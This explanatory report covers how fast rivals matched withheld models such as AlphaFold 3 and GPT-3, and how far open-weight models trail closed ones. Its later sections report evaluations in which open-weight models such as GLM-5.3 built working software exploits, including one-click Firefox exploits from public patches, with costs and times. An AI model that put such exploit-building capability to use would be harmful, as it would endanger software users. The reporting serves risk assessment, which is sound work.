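Rivals took about three months to match AlphaFold 3 if HelixFold3 counts, and about five if companies must also be able to use the matching model. Both figures assume the rival models were about as good as the original. The developers of Chai-1 and Boltz-1 claimed accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's, but a developer's claim is weaker evidence than an independent comparison. Such comparisons are easier for proteins than for chatbots because laboratories have measured the shapes of many proteins.

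DeepMind's own release in November was limited. Academics could download the code (Callaway, 2024, *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*), but to get the weights they had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). DeepMind therefore withheld the files from academics for about six months, and drug companies still could not use them commercially.

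DeepMind had a commercial reason for that limit, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs. But Chai-1 was already available to other drug companies, so the limit could no longer keep similar tools from them. Jonathan Weissman, a biologist who had not worked on Boltz-1, told MIT News he expected wider access to lead to a wave of discoveries.

### Why GPT-3 took two years to copy

Four groups published their own versions of AlphaFold 3 within about six months. GPT-3 took much longer to copy, mainly because of the cost. Ben Cottier examined its spread in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study that covered nine models and drew on conversations with about 30 experts.

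Cottier found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, but did not publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, came out in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and researchers needed approval to download the weights. DeepMind therefore caught up 16 months before outside researchers could get an equivalent model.

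Computing power was the main obstacle for rivals, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train very large models. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, with a 90% confidence interval of $15 million to $130 million. Meta spent about $6 million on OPT-175B. It had more efficient chips and could use methods and software that other developers had published since 2020.

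Cottier judged that publicity about GPT-3 did the most to speed up the copying, followed by donated computing power and open-source training tools. NVIDIA had published one of those tools, Megatron, during the dispute over GPT-2, and Meta later used it for OPT-175B.

Smaller details, such as training settings and code, mattered less. EleutherAI, an independent research group, saved about a month by reusing the training settings in OpenAI's paper, and lost about two months because no suitable code was available. Withholding such details can slow a small group, but would have made little difference to Google or DeepMind. Cottier warns that many of these estimates could be several times too high or too low, and that they come from only a few models of the same kind.

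### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI found that between January 2023 and October 2025, the best open-weight models took an average of 3.5 months to catch up with the best closed ones, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in 2024 Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a time.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. This method is lenient because it counts a model as having caught up even if its score is slightly lower. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the lag rose to six months.

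*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used a different set of programming tests and found a similar pattern. Open-weight models needed more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came out only about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but did not fully match it.

Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the lag, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions. It also notes that leading companies do not always release their best models. The lag therefore measures how long it takes before people can download an equivalent of a model already on sale, and the developer may be withholding a more capable one.

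AISI measured the lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

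The resulting estimate of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI had found for models released between January and September 2025. A Lyptus Research study, which The Decoder describes, estimated a lag of 5.7 months from a separate set of hacking tasks. Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 in October was at the upper end of AISI's range, so the lag may have stopped shrinking, although the two methods differ.

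The date of the first open-weight match often matters more for misuse than the date of the first hosted match. For Mythos Preview, the open-weight match, GLM-5.3, arrived about three to four months after the hosted one, GPT-5.5.

### Does announcing a model speed up rivals?

Learning that something can be built may help a large laboratory more than getting the code. Before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to make a similar model, according to Rethink Priorities, but had not realised how useful one would be. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and the benefits of larger models, another developer would have needed about six months to make either discovery (90% confidence interval: one to 18 months). Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that his colleagues had already started building larger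 language models, but that GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push.

Releasing a product probably speeds up rivals more than publishing a paper does. Interest in GPT-3 grew most after people with access to the API began posting examples of what it could do. Google's announcement of LaMDA caused no rush to release chatbots in the following 18 months, whereas ChatGPT caused one within weeks.

Keeping a model secret would slow rivals more than announcing it without releasing it. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed its paper on GPT-3 by four months and DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher by nine, partly to postpone wide access to such models. He thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, but did not calculate by how much. Secrecy is less suitable when outsiders need to prepare for a model, as they did for Mythos Preview.

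### Who could use the match, and what defenders did first

The number of people who could do harm with a matching model also depends on the skills and resources needed to run it. In 2022, Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could run a model like GPT-3 independently. Generating 150 million words in a day cost about $240 in computing power, but setting up the model would take a very good computer science graduate about three months. Producing as much text as 1% of all Twitter posts for a year would take ten specialists and about $410,000, including their pay.

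Some attacks now need far fewer resources. Kumari reports that Anthropic's testers used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to combine two known flaws into a working exploit. The work took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. But the testers knew what to look for, and a novice might not have got the same result.

The time rivals took to match a withheld model also doesn't measure what defenders did in the meantime. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare, but the slow patching of open-source software after Mythos Preview shows that they may not finish before rivals catch up.

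A patch does not protect users until it reaches them, and it can help attackers by showing where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test using Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The exploits would have required only one click from a victim.
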